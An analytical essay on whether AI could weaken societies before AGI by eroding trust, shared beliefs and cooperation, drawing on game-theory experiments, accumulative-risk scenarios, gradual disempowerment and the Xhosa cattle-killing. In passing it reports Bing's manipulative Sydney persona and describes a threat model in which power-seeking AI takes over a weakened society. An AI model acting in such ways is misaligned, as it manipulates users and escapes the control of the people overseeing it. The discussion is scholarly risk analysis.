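# How AI could weaken human societies before AGI exists, through its effects on shared beliefs and cooperation

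## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns what such a system might do once it exists. Some writers worry that less capable AI could seriously weaken human societies before then, by changing what people believe about minds, what they believe in common, and how readily they cooperate. This could happen without any machine escaping human control, if people stopped expecting honesty and decent behaviour from strangers and so could no longer do things they used to do together.

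People who accept this can still disagree widely about how severe the harm is. The harm claim is only that AI causes some social damage before AGI, and a single well-documented case would establish it. The decline claim is that AI does enough damage to leave a society worse at cooperating or at working out what is true, even after counting the ways AI helps and people adapt. The catastrophe claim is that this decline is, or leads to, an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Evidence for the harm claim is weak evidence for the decline claim, and weaker still for the catastrophe claim.

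*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "existential catastrophe" for a range of outcomes, including extinction, civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. An outcome counts only if nobody can undo it, so a society that loses its trust for thirty years and then rebuilds it has suffered badly but has not undergone an existential catastrophe. Distrust seems unlikely to end humanity's prospects directly, so the more plausible form of the catastrophe claim treats social decline as a risk factor, a condition that makes catastrophe more likely without itself being one. For instance, distrust of health authorities makes a pandemic harder to contain. This form of the claim can hold with much less damage than a collapse, but supporting it requires some estimate of how much social decline raises the odds of catastrophe, which evidence of decline alone doesn't provide.

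### Where the worry came from

The worry predates ChatGPT. In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) reviewed arguments that AI could change science, cooperation, power, values and epistemics (how a society produces, spreads and evaluates information) for a century or more.

Their argument about trust appears in the part on epistemics. AI makes convincing falsehoods easy to produce, and persuasion tools can tailor a message to each reader. If many groups use such tools for rival causes, the public may splinter into communities that barely talk to each other. As people learn that this is happening, they find it harder to trust any source, even an honest one. Sources that several political camps once accepted lose their standing, and collective action gets harder. As an example, they attribute vaccine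 and mask hesitancy during Covid-19 to insufficient trust in public health advice. They had in mind social media recommendation algorithms and GPT-3, a text generator from 2020, so the argument does not depend on AGI.

The argument was a chain of possibilities drawn from a literature review that didn't measure any of the links. The Covid example shows that distrust is harmful, but not that AI causes it.

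The part on cooperation dealt mainly with states and other powerful actors. AI might help them cooperate by improving translation or making commitments more credible, or it might push them into war by automating military decisions. Clarke and Whittlestone thought the harmful effects more likely given the trends at the time, because the capabilities that worsen conflict were drawing more investment. On values, they observed that competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has. Japan, for example, largely did without firearms for over two centuries, then took them up again under the threat of Western colonisation. AI could ease competitive pressure by helping rivals reach agreements, or it could leave people with even less say. The survey barely covered whether ordinary people would keep cooperating with strangers, and it did not cover how talking machines might change people's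 ideas about minds.

### What "before AGI" means

People disagree about when the period "before AGI exists" ends, because they define AGI differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of definition requires a system to match humans in every area, so excelling in some cannot make up for a gap in another. OpenAI instead defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *Will AGI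 destabilize liberal institutions?*).

Others think AGI is already here. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does, because no individual human knows everything or solves every problem either. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026) found that researchers were also divided in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not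 have to learn from the whole internet first.

The claim requires only that the harm does not depend on AGI, so its truth does not depend on when AGI arrives, a date that varies with the definition. To test the claim, we can ask which ability does the damage and whether a system can have that ability while lacking others. One example is the ability to pass for a person in a text chat. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that researchers there found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. GPT-5, a later model, still fell 43 points short of AGI on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Any effect that passing for human has on trust can therefore occur before AGI.

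The same goes for some harms that people list under AGI. Keep The Future Human, a campaign for limits on AGI, warns that powerful AI could make expensive activities trivially easy and so destabilise social arrangements that rely on those activities staying expensive. An AI system only needs to be good at the activity to have this effect. Harms from replacing most human workers are a harder case, because an AI that could replace them might count as AGI under OpenAI's definition. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive matter here only because they give an idea of how long the other harms could build up before then.

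### Cooperation as a game

Cooperating means giving something up to benefit others, usually in the expectation that they will do the same. Economists study it with the public goods game. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes a version in which four players get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players, regardless of how much each contributed. A player who contributes *c* tokens ends with 20 − *c* + 0.4 × (all tokens contributed), because each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens and each player gets a quarter of that.

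| What the players do | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 32 | – |
| Three give 20, one gives nothing | 24 | 44 |
| One gives 20, three give nothing | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 |

For every token given, the giver loses a net 0.6, whatever the others do, and the group gains a net 0.6. Selfish players therefore give nothing, and four of them end with 20 each, when they could have had 32 each if they had all given everything.

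Real players do better than that, at least at first. In *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), Americans played this game once online, and members of four-person groups gave an average of 13.63 of their 20 tokens. Players give less as the game is repeated. In *Justine Effect*, an experiment that used Czech crowns, average contributions fell from 10.98 in the first round to 2.98 in the sixth.

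People appear to give less partly because they expect others to give less. Wu and colleagues also ran groups of 20 with the same multiplier, so each token given returned much less to its giver. These players gave 11.02 tokens and expected 9.64 from the others, while players in groups of four expected 11.48. The lower expectations statistically accounted for part of the drop in giving. This evidence is limited because players stated their expectations after choosing, so some may have assumed that others would choose as they had. The evidence is also weaker because groups of 40, where each token returned even less, did not differ reliably from groups of four.

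### What keeps strangers cooperating

The simplest remedy is direct reciprocity, in which I help you today because you can help me tomorrow. It is one of five mechanisms in Nowak (2006), *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*. It works only between people who may meet again, such as neighbours.

Reputation fills some of the gap, because helping a stranger can benefit the helper if third parties reward people who have helped others. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998) derives a condition for reputation to sustain cooperation. The probability of knowing the recipient's reputation must exceed what the helper gives up divided by what the recipient gains. If the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 4, people need to know the recipient's reputation more than a quarter of the time.

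*The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related result for trust. In its model, a person repays trust only if they care enough about the future, and the minimum patience required is at best *c*/(*pqr*), where *c* is the cost of repaying, *p* the chance that future partners observe it, *q* how often such encounters come up, and *r* the value of being trusted. With the paper's illustrative values of *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 2, this simplifies to *c*/*p*. With *c* = 0.2, if others observe a quarter of such acts, anyone who values the next round at 80% or more of the present one will cooperate. If they observe only a fifth, the threshold reaches 100% and nobody cooperates. In this model, a small loss of visibility can end cooperation that was already close to failing.

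Societies can get around this by building institutions. Villagers in rural Japan could not easily see who was overusing the communal forest, so they hired monitors, called detectives, to catch and fine offenders. Keeping the detectives honest was easier, because villagers were likely to notice if one took bribes. Lie-Panis and colleagues show that an efficient institution of this kind can turn weak concern for reputation into strong incentives. The arrangement therefore depends on how well people can tell an honest detective from a corrupt one.

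Researchers disagree about whether reputation can sustain cooperation in large groups. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, find that concern for reputation within a small group can undermine cooperation in a larger one, since actions that win approval in a clan may harm the nation. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, reply that people in this model can seek help only within their own group.

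Punishment is a blunter way to sustain cooperation. When the players in *Justine Effect* could penalise one another, contributions rose slightly over the six rounds, from 11.06 to 12.38, instead of collapsing. Words alone are less effective over the long term, as the title of *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* states. Punishment also supports whatever norm a group has, and *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a game designed to test this with norms that waste the group's money.

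Strangers can send each other credible signals. A costly signal is an action that people believe because faking it would not be worthwhile. A mental proof, in Wojtowicz and DeDeo's term, is an observable action that certifies a fact about the actor's mind.

### Shared belief and common knowledge

Reputation depends on people knowing who did what and agreeing on what it means. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes a social norm as containing a rule for how to act towards people of good or bad standing and a rule for updating someone's standing after they act. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* discusses a norm called Stern Judging, under which refusing to help a bad person earns a good reputation.

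Suppose Anna believes Carl is a cheat and turns him away, while Ben believes Carl is honest. Ben sees Anna refuse an honest man and thinks less of her. When Ben later refuses Anna, her friends think less of him. One disagreement about Carl has broken down cooperation, even though everyone followed the norm. Communities have long dealt with this by setting up institutions that make reputations public, so that Anna and Ben start from the same view of Carl. That view is a shared belief, meaning one that most members of a group hold and act on, and it can support cooperation even if it is false.

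Common knowledge is stricter. It requires that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose each of the four players from the earlier example is willing to give as long as the others do. If each privately gets a note saying so, they may still hold back, because player one doesn't know whether player two got a note, and a player two without one might give nothing. If the same note is read aloud to all four in one room, that doubt disappears. The reading changes what each player can assume about the others, but not the facts or anyone's motives. So it could matter that people see the same news, and see one another seeing it, even if everyone's private information stays accurate.

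### Trust, and beliefs about minds

Social trust is the expectation that strangers will mostly behave decently. In surveys, researchers usually ask whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful. In experiments, they use a trust game. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports one with 7,236 people in six wealthy countries. One player gets 10 units of money and may send any part of it to an anonymous stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to return. On average, senders sent 60% of their money.

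People who expected more back from a stranger sent more. But the best predictor was how much the same person gave away in a separate game where the recipient could return nothing. So trusting a stranger seems to depend partly on what people expect the stranger to do and partly on how much they care about the stranger's welfare. AI could damage trust by making the evidence behind those expectations less reliable, or by changing how much people care. If it did only the first, a good deal of cooperation might survive.

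Caring about others depends in part on mind perception, which is people's judgments about what has a mind and what kind of mind it has. Psychologists commonly describe these judgments along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Most people would credit a newborn baby with much experience and very little agency, and a chess computer with some agency and no experience. People hold something responsible for its actions if they think it has agency, and they try not to hurt it if they think it can feel. Dehumanization means seeing a person as having less of a human mind, often only slightly less and without intending to.

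Conversational AI is hard to place on both dimensions, since it plans, answers and sounds considerate, but whether it can feel remains in dispute. A January 2025 essay published by Imagining the Digital Future predicted that coming to terms with such "alien minds" would be one of the big trends of the next decade. People who spend hours a day with a kind-sounding machine that they believe feels nothing might start to treat kind words from other people as weaker evidence of feeling. They might equally come to value feeling more, as something people have and machines lack.

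## The view that small social harms add up to catastrophe

None of the social harms that people blame on today's AI looks able to end humanity's prospects by itself. A country can recover from widespread fake videos or a few bad years for jobs. But some philosophers and AI researchers think many smaller harms could together cause a catastrophe, by weakening a society until it cannot recover from the next shock or until its people have little say in how it is run.

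### A weakened society and a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes it abruptly. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this accumulation to climate change, where each emission seems minor but together they can do permanent damage.

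Kasirzadeh's argument uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance in one part can spread to connected parts and grow, as when one failing power station brings down a whole grid. Past some threshold, the system may change suddenly and not change back. She thinks economies, governments and armed forces are connected closely enough for AI harms to spread between them like this.

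She illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the harms in it:

- Manipulation: AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and keep adjusting it, and fakes are so common that reasoned public debate is nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small private labs use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer easily tell whether a document, or a message from a friend, is genuine.
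- Surveillance and erosion of Trust: Democracies monitor their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people behave differently because someone might be watching.
- Economic destabilisation: Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc.
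- Rights infringement: Constant data collection destroys privacy, people keep dissenting opinions to themselves, and AI profiling singles some of them out unfairly.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and people riot as services fail. Years of propaganda have left them so distrustful and divided that efforts to restore order stall. AI systems in hospitals and communications make more serious errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

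Distrust acts as a risk factor in this story because it makes the disaster harder to end, though it doesn't start it. An attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the years of accumulated harm. Surveillance, lost rights and engineered pathogens have no specific part in the collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that past civilisations were much less connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted the whole world. Covid does show how fast a crisis can spread, but most of the disruption ended within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a crisis of this kind would be permanent. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to find a gradual build-up of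 harms less plausible than a decisive catastrophe. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, how to detect them, and how to estimate the chance of crossing one.

### How one harm could worsen the rest

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, is more specific about how harms could combine. He assumes a world that at first looks much like the present one, with power shared among many governments, companies and other human institutions. Change speeds up, but people can still keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools. AI agents become common, but none resembles the hypothetical paperclip maximiser, which conquers the world for resources to make more paperclips. Bales also assumes that AI improves quickly, matches or beats people at many tasks, and spreads through the economy, the military and research, so his scenario may run past the point at which some people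 would say AGI exists.

His model consists of three claims.

HARMS is the claim that AI will cause harm in several distinct ways. He counts harms as distinct only if it is natural and useful to treat them separately. Otherwise, disinformation on Monday and disinformation on Tuesday could count as two harms. His list includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. He does not exaggerate the evidence for each, and thinks, for instance, that disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results by early 2025.

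INTERACTION is the claim that these harms together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Some pairs of harms might worsen each other directly. Cyberattacks could spread the knowledge needed to build AI-designed weapons, and people whom inequality has alienated might believe disinformation more readily. But Bales relies mainly on a more general argument, that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with problems of any kind. He describes four ways this could happen:

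- Unemployment and inequality could leave many ambitious people feeling shut out of the elite. They may try to overthrow it with the support of an angry public, and the resulting unrest weakens the state.
- Dealing with AI harms takes money, staff and attention away from other problems, as Covid did in British hospitals. Repeated disasters can also leave people too worn out to respond.
- Rich people can protect themselves, for example by using a private hospital when an accident closes the public one. So the people with the most power to fix a problem may notice it least.
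- Disinformation gives people false beliefs and makes them distrust good sources, so they struggle to agree on what the problem is.

The last of these is close to Clarke and Whittlestone's 2022 argument. Bales adds that the damage extends beyond the topic people are misinformed about. For example, a public that can't agree on basic facts will also handle a cyberattack badly.

CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm will be, or will lead to, an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three routes. Power could become so concentrated that a few dictators, companies or countries control the world permanently. Competition could push people to hand most important decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow or badly chosen goals. Power-seeking AI could also take over, more easily if society is in disarray. The last two routes require AI that is much better than people at many things. Bales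 also mentions in a footnote, without developing the point, that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. This route seems the most likely to lead to catastrophe before AGI, since it requires no further advance in AI.

Bales does not claim that any of this is more likely than not. He compares his work to NASA studying how a space mission could fail, where the aim is to find failures plausible enough to investigate. He probably achieves that modest goal for HARMS, but INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE are harder to assess.

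### Decline without a crash

A society could also suffer a catastrophe without collapsing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. They think these systems serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without people, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

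In the US, about 60% of output goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, people would earn and spend less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Governments depend on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them, and AI could put every government in that position.

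Using one system to repair another may not help. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay an income to everyone who has lost their job. Those people could then afford what they need, but they would depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

This part of the argument depends on AI that can replace most workers, so it may not apply before AGI. The part about culture could apply with less capable AI, because AI can already write, talk and recommend things to people.

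### What changes when AI carries culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They treat it as something that evolves. Ideas and practices vary, people copy some more than others, and the ones people copy most become common. Those are not necessarily good for people. An idea can spread because it is useful, but also because it exploits a weakness or because people force it on one another.

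They think human participation has nevertheless kept culture roughly in line with people's interests. Useful ideas, such as recipes, money and ways of settling disputes, help the communities that adopt them, and those communities then pass the ideas on. Very harmful practices tend to disappear because the communities that keep them lose out to others. People also shape culture deliberately, through education, criticism and decisions about what to publish. These protections are weak enough that cruel customs can last for centuries, but they limit how harmful culture becomes.

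*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) uses cake recipes to explain why we rarely notice the limits. No recipe is millions of words long, and none kills the cook. Human cooks would not have passed on such recipes, so nobody had to ban them.

AI could take over creating culture, passing it on and choosing what to keep. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to welcome much of this. Few people have a friend with unlimited patience, but a chatbot can offer something similar at any hour. AI can also make stories, songs and pictures cheaply and tailor them to one person. Once enough of culture is made and shared through AI, people who avoid AI may find it hard to take part in culture at all.

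As a result, some ideas might spread because AI systems reproduce them easily, whether or not people benefit. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, manipulative persona known as Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1, would start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit gives a similar example from May 2024, when Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote an article, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue.

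Both examples show that material can loop from AI to people and back into AI. Researchers use models of cultural and knowledge collapse to explore what happens if such loops continue. But neither example did much harm, and people noticed both. AI companies now usually adjust their products to stop the Sydney persona from appearing. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this kind of correction will become harder.

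They fear this partly because AI could speed up cultural change. Societies took years to learn to handle spam, online radicalisation and addictive apps. AI could test huge numbers of messages to find the most gripping conspiracy theory or the most divisive political story, then produce a new one before people had learned to resist the last. This could happen even if what spread still depended on human taste.

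The most serious change would be the loss of the limit on how much harm an ideology can do. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them, but if AI systems could sustain it, it could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which human culture thrives but matters less and less, and a worse one, in which culture becomes impossible for people to understand and works against them. They compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

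Catastrophe seems unlikely before AGI. Companies currently train chatbots largely on human writing and sell them to human customers, so human preferences still have much influence over which ideas spread. This limit on harm would disappear only if AI systems could create, spread and act on ideas with little need for people. Faster change and a bias towards ideas that AI reproduces easily could come much sooner, but they would support the claim of decline better than the claim of catastrophe.

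### A belief that ruined a society

Kulveit's main historical example is the cattle-killing among the Xhosa, a people of what is now South Africa. In 1856 a young woman named Nongqawuse reported a vision that the dead would rise and bring better cattle if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. According to *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987), about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed over the next thirteen months. They killed an estimated 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved to death, at least another 40,000 left home to look for food, and the colonial government gave away almost all the land the Xhosa still held.

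Kulveit points out that nobody believes the prophecy today, and he thinks this is because it destroyed the community that believed it. He compares it to a virus, which spreads badly if it kills its hosts too quickly. This limits how deadly a successful virus can be, but not to a species it infects only occasionally, because the virus can spread without that species. If ideas came to spread mainly among AI systems, people would be like that occasional host.

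He thinks people are more likely to adopt beliefs that persuade them to spend their resources on spreading those beliefs through AI than to destroy themselves as directly as the Xhosa did. In the comments, he mentions, for example, the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and deserve its wealth. He thinks votes and money would not protect people from this because culture shapes how they want to use them, and he says the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle if they had held a vote.

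A European cattle disease called lungsickness had reached the Cape by ship in 1853 and soon spread to Xhosa herds. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. Many Xhosa were already killing their animals before the movement began, rather than lose them to the disease, and at least five earlier prophets had been active in 1855. The Xhosa had also lost a series of wars and much of their land. Peires concludes that their beliefs were "neither irrational nor atavistic". The prophecy explained a real disaster in terms people already accepted and gave them instructions for dealing with it.

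The belief also survived when nothing happened on the first promised date, 16 August 1856. The Xhosa king Sarhili said this was because people had sold cattle they should have sacrificed, and people kept killing their cattle. So a shared belief can survive a failed prediction, at least for a time, if trusted people can explain the failure away.

Historians disagree about the causes of the cattle killing. Slingers (2022), in *Nongqawuse's Prophecies Revisited*, argues that scholars have paid too much attention to material causes and too little to Xhosa religion. An opinion article in Daily Maverick (2025) rejects the usual story as colonial and treats the killing as an attempt to stop the disease. The evidence is also one-sided. South African History Online's *Cattle Killing Movement* warns that most surviving sources come from the archives of colonialists and their supporters.

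War, land loss and disease had already weakened the Xhosa before the prophecy, and a colonial government was ready to take advantage of their hunger. These facts weaken the comparison with AI and make the case a better example of several harms combining, as Kasirzadeh and Bales describe, than of one belief causing a disaster by itself.

The belief also didn't die out as completely as Kulveit suggests. Peires describes a tradition of prophecy that predated the cattle-killing and remained influential well into the twentieth century. The later prophecy he quotes promises a reign of lasting peace and doesn't mention killing cattle. Kulveit could reply that his theory predicts this, since the hope survived without the deadly instruction. The Xhosa also survived, and one reader commented under Kulveit's post that they now number more than nine million.

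Another reader asked why ideas that can spread without people would harm them rather than have no effect on them. Removing a limit on harm makes more harm possible but doesn't cause any. The Xhosa example doesn't show why such ideas would cause harm, because only people carried the prophecy. Kulveit would have to answer that ideas compete for resources and people have resources worth taking. That seems plausible, but the ideas that spread best among AI systems might just as well exploit quirks of those systems and mean nothing to people.

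Another commenter compares AI with social media, where platforms already spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them do well. The commenter thinks AI will most plausibly have similar effects, harmful but not existential, and puts the chance of existential harm at perhaps 10% if people have trustworthy AGI advisers. That estimate is only a guess, but the comparison is useful because social media is a real case in which something other than human judgment helps determine what spreads.

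### Do many harms have to make a worse whole?

INTERACTION does not follow from HARMS, because harms can also reduce one another. Suppose AI causes five harms, each of which would do 10 units of damage if nobody responded, and society can prevent 60% of the damage from any harm it faces alone. If the harms don't affect one another, each does 4 units of damage, for a total of 20. If each harm weakens society's response to the other four, lowering the share of damage prevented by 5 percentage points each time, society prevents only 40% and the total rises to 30. If each harm instead makes people more alert to the other four, raising that share by 5 points each time, society prevents 80% and the total falls to 10.

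A real harm could either worsen other harms or reduce them. Bales accepts that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, constant surveillance ought to make it harder to organise an attack on the power grids of three continents, but she doesn't account for this.

Bales's argument about capacity is still a good reason to expect some harms to reinforce one another. The same governments, courts and news organisations deal with many problems, so weakening them makes many problems worse at once. But his evidence comes mostly from inequality in past societies and from Covid. Neither shows how much AI changes a society's capacity, or in which direction.

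Harms that reinforce one another may still level off. Bales imagines disinformation disrupting the economy, which costs people their jobs, which alienates them and makes them more open to disinformation. If each trip round this loop adds half as much harm as the one before, an initial harm of 1 levels off at 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If each trip adds nine-tenths as much, it levels off at 10. In general, if each trip adds *g* times as much harm as the one before, the total levels off at 1/(1 − *g*) when *g* is below 1 and grows without limit when *g* is 1 or more. Bales notes that loops are most worrying when the added harm shrinks slowly or not at all, but neither he nor Kasirzadeh estimates how fast it shrinks. Without such an estimate, we can't tell whether a loop would leave a society somewhat worse off but stable, or cause it to collapse.

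Bales also explicitly sets AI's benefits aside, because he wants to study the cases where things go most wrong. He accepts that a full assessment would have to ask whether the benefits prevent the harms. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it means he can't say how likely the catastrophe is, or even whether AI weakens society overall, as the decline claim holds.

The omission matters more because many of the benefits affect the capacity that Bales's argument depends on. AI can help to secure software, detect phishing and disinformation, and make governments more effective. In the example of the five harms, Bales counts the ways the 60% could fall but not the ways it could rise. Engineers assessing the risk of a spacecraft failing would also count its backup systems. Critics similarly complain that these scenarios mostly leave out public resistance.

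### A decline that began before AI

Some of the decline these writers fear may have started before most people had used a chatbot. In the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, the share of US adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so it can't explain much of the rise. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues, without relying on AI, that culture could drift in harmful directions because the feedback that used to favour practices good for people has weakened.

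The argument assumes that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, which is a problem if they were already failing people. AI may then only be speeding up an older decline, and a fall in trust after 2022 would be weak evidence of AI's effects, since trust might have fallen anyway.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much popular content AI produces, how many people have close relationships with AI, and how many major company decisions AI makes. These measurements would show how much people rely on AI but not how it affects them, so they would not settle whether small social harms add up to catastrophe. For example, AI could write most of what people read without changing how they treat strangers. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that for many of the social systems they discuss, we have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. Kasirzadeh's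 theory of accumulating risk is also hard to check against a trend because it allows for temporary recoveries, so a few years of improvement would be consistent with it.

A better test would measure whether the decline became faster than it was before AI, and whether it sped up most among the people or places that use AI most. Even this could mislead, since early users differ from other people in many ways. Researchers could also look for effects that only AI could have, such as people doubting a genuine message because they suspect a machine wrote it.

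Peires makes a similar argument about the Xhosa. Lungsickness spread all over Africa, but it led to nothing like the cattle-killing anywhere else. He concludes that the disease was necessary for the disaster but could not have caused it alone, and that it affected the Xhosa so badly because they were already "an exceptionally battered and divided society". AI is likewise spreading to countries in very different conditions. If cooperation fell only where trust was already falling, AI would be at most part of the cause. It could still be the most important part in those countries, because a small additional harm can be enough to cause disaster in a society that is already weak. Evidence that the decline began before AI would therefore make it less likely that AI is the main cause, but more likely that AI could trigger something worse.

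## The view that AI removes the evidence people use to trust strangers

AI could make people doubt genuine messages even if most of its users were honest. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) argue in *Undermining Mental Proof* that people judge strangers partly by how much thought their actions must have taken. A detailed apology or a well-researched letter used to show that its sender had done some thinking. AI can now do much of that thinking, so such messages are weaker evidence about their senders.

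### Why people need proof

Two people trying to find each other at a station can say where they are and be believed, because neither gains by lying. When someone could gain by lying, their word alone is not enough to trust them. A borrower who means to repay a loan and one who means to disappear will both promise to repay, so the lender learns nothing from the promise. This also hurts the honest borrower, because the lender has no reason to believe them.

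Reputation and punishment discourage some lies. But two people who have just met have no reputation with each other, courts are weak in many places, and nobody can easily check a claim such as "I care about you". Wojtowicz and DeDeo think people in these situations rely on mental proofs, which can work as costly signals, proofs of knowledge, or both.

### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence used costly signals in 1973 to explain why students might take degrees in subjects they will never use. If a degree is much easier for able students, it may be worth the effort only for them. An employer can then treat the degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

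Biologists use the same idea to explain why Thomson's gazelles seem to waste energy by leaping high into the air when wild dogs are near. Gazelles that leap more vigorously are better at escaping, and the dogs tend to chase the ones that leap less, so the dogs and the fitter gazelles both avoid a pointless chase.

A signal is good evidence only if it is worth sending for one kind of person and not for the other. Being hard to send is not enough, because a pretender will also make a great effort for a greater reward. In Spence's example, both kinds of people get the same reward, but one finds the signal harder to send. Sometimes the effort is the same and the rewards differ. For example, anyone could give up a Sunday to help a new neighbour move in, but it is worth it mainly to someone who hopes to get on with that neighbour for years.

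### Proofs of knowledge

People also need to show that they know or understand something, often something they can't put into words. Wojtowicz and DeDeo borrow a framework for this that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff set out in cryptography in 1985. A good test is complete, meaning that a person who has the knowledge can always pass, and valid, meaning that a person who lacks it will almost certainly fail.

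Suppose a woman says she can tell two brands of cola apart by taste. A friend picks one brand at random, pours it out of her sight, and asks her which it is. If she can tell them apart, she will always pass the test. If she is guessing, she has a 1 in 2 chance of being right once and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. The friend can make the test as strict as he likes by pouring more cups, and he never has to learn how she does it.

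Job interviews and oral exams work similarly, though less exactly. They have an advantage over written work because the examiner can choose each question after hearing the last answer, whereas a writer has to anticipate every question.

AI weakens the tests people use to decide whether to trust a stranger's expertise. An expert can still pass by giving a good answer, but so can someone who knows little and uses a chatbot.

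### Why thinking made good evidence

Both kinds of proof often depended on thinking being scarce. People have limited attention, so an hour spent on one person's problem can't be spent on anything else. Money can also serve as a signal, but some people have far more of it than others, while most people could at least find an evening to think about a letter.

This was never a perfect guarantee. People have long copied letters from templates or asked a friend who writes well to write for them. But a ghostwriter usually wants money or a favour in return, and readers can often identify a copied text. AI is cheap, available to almost anyone, and can write something new each time.

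### An apology and a subculture

A sincere apology usually combines a costly signal with a proof of knowledge. Trust is low when someone apologises, because they have just given the other person a reason to expect more bad behaviour. Wojtowicz and DeDeo follow the psychiatrist Aaron Lazare, who thought an effective apology has to identify who wronged whom, describe what happened in detail, recognise the harm, and accept that the behaviour broke a norm.

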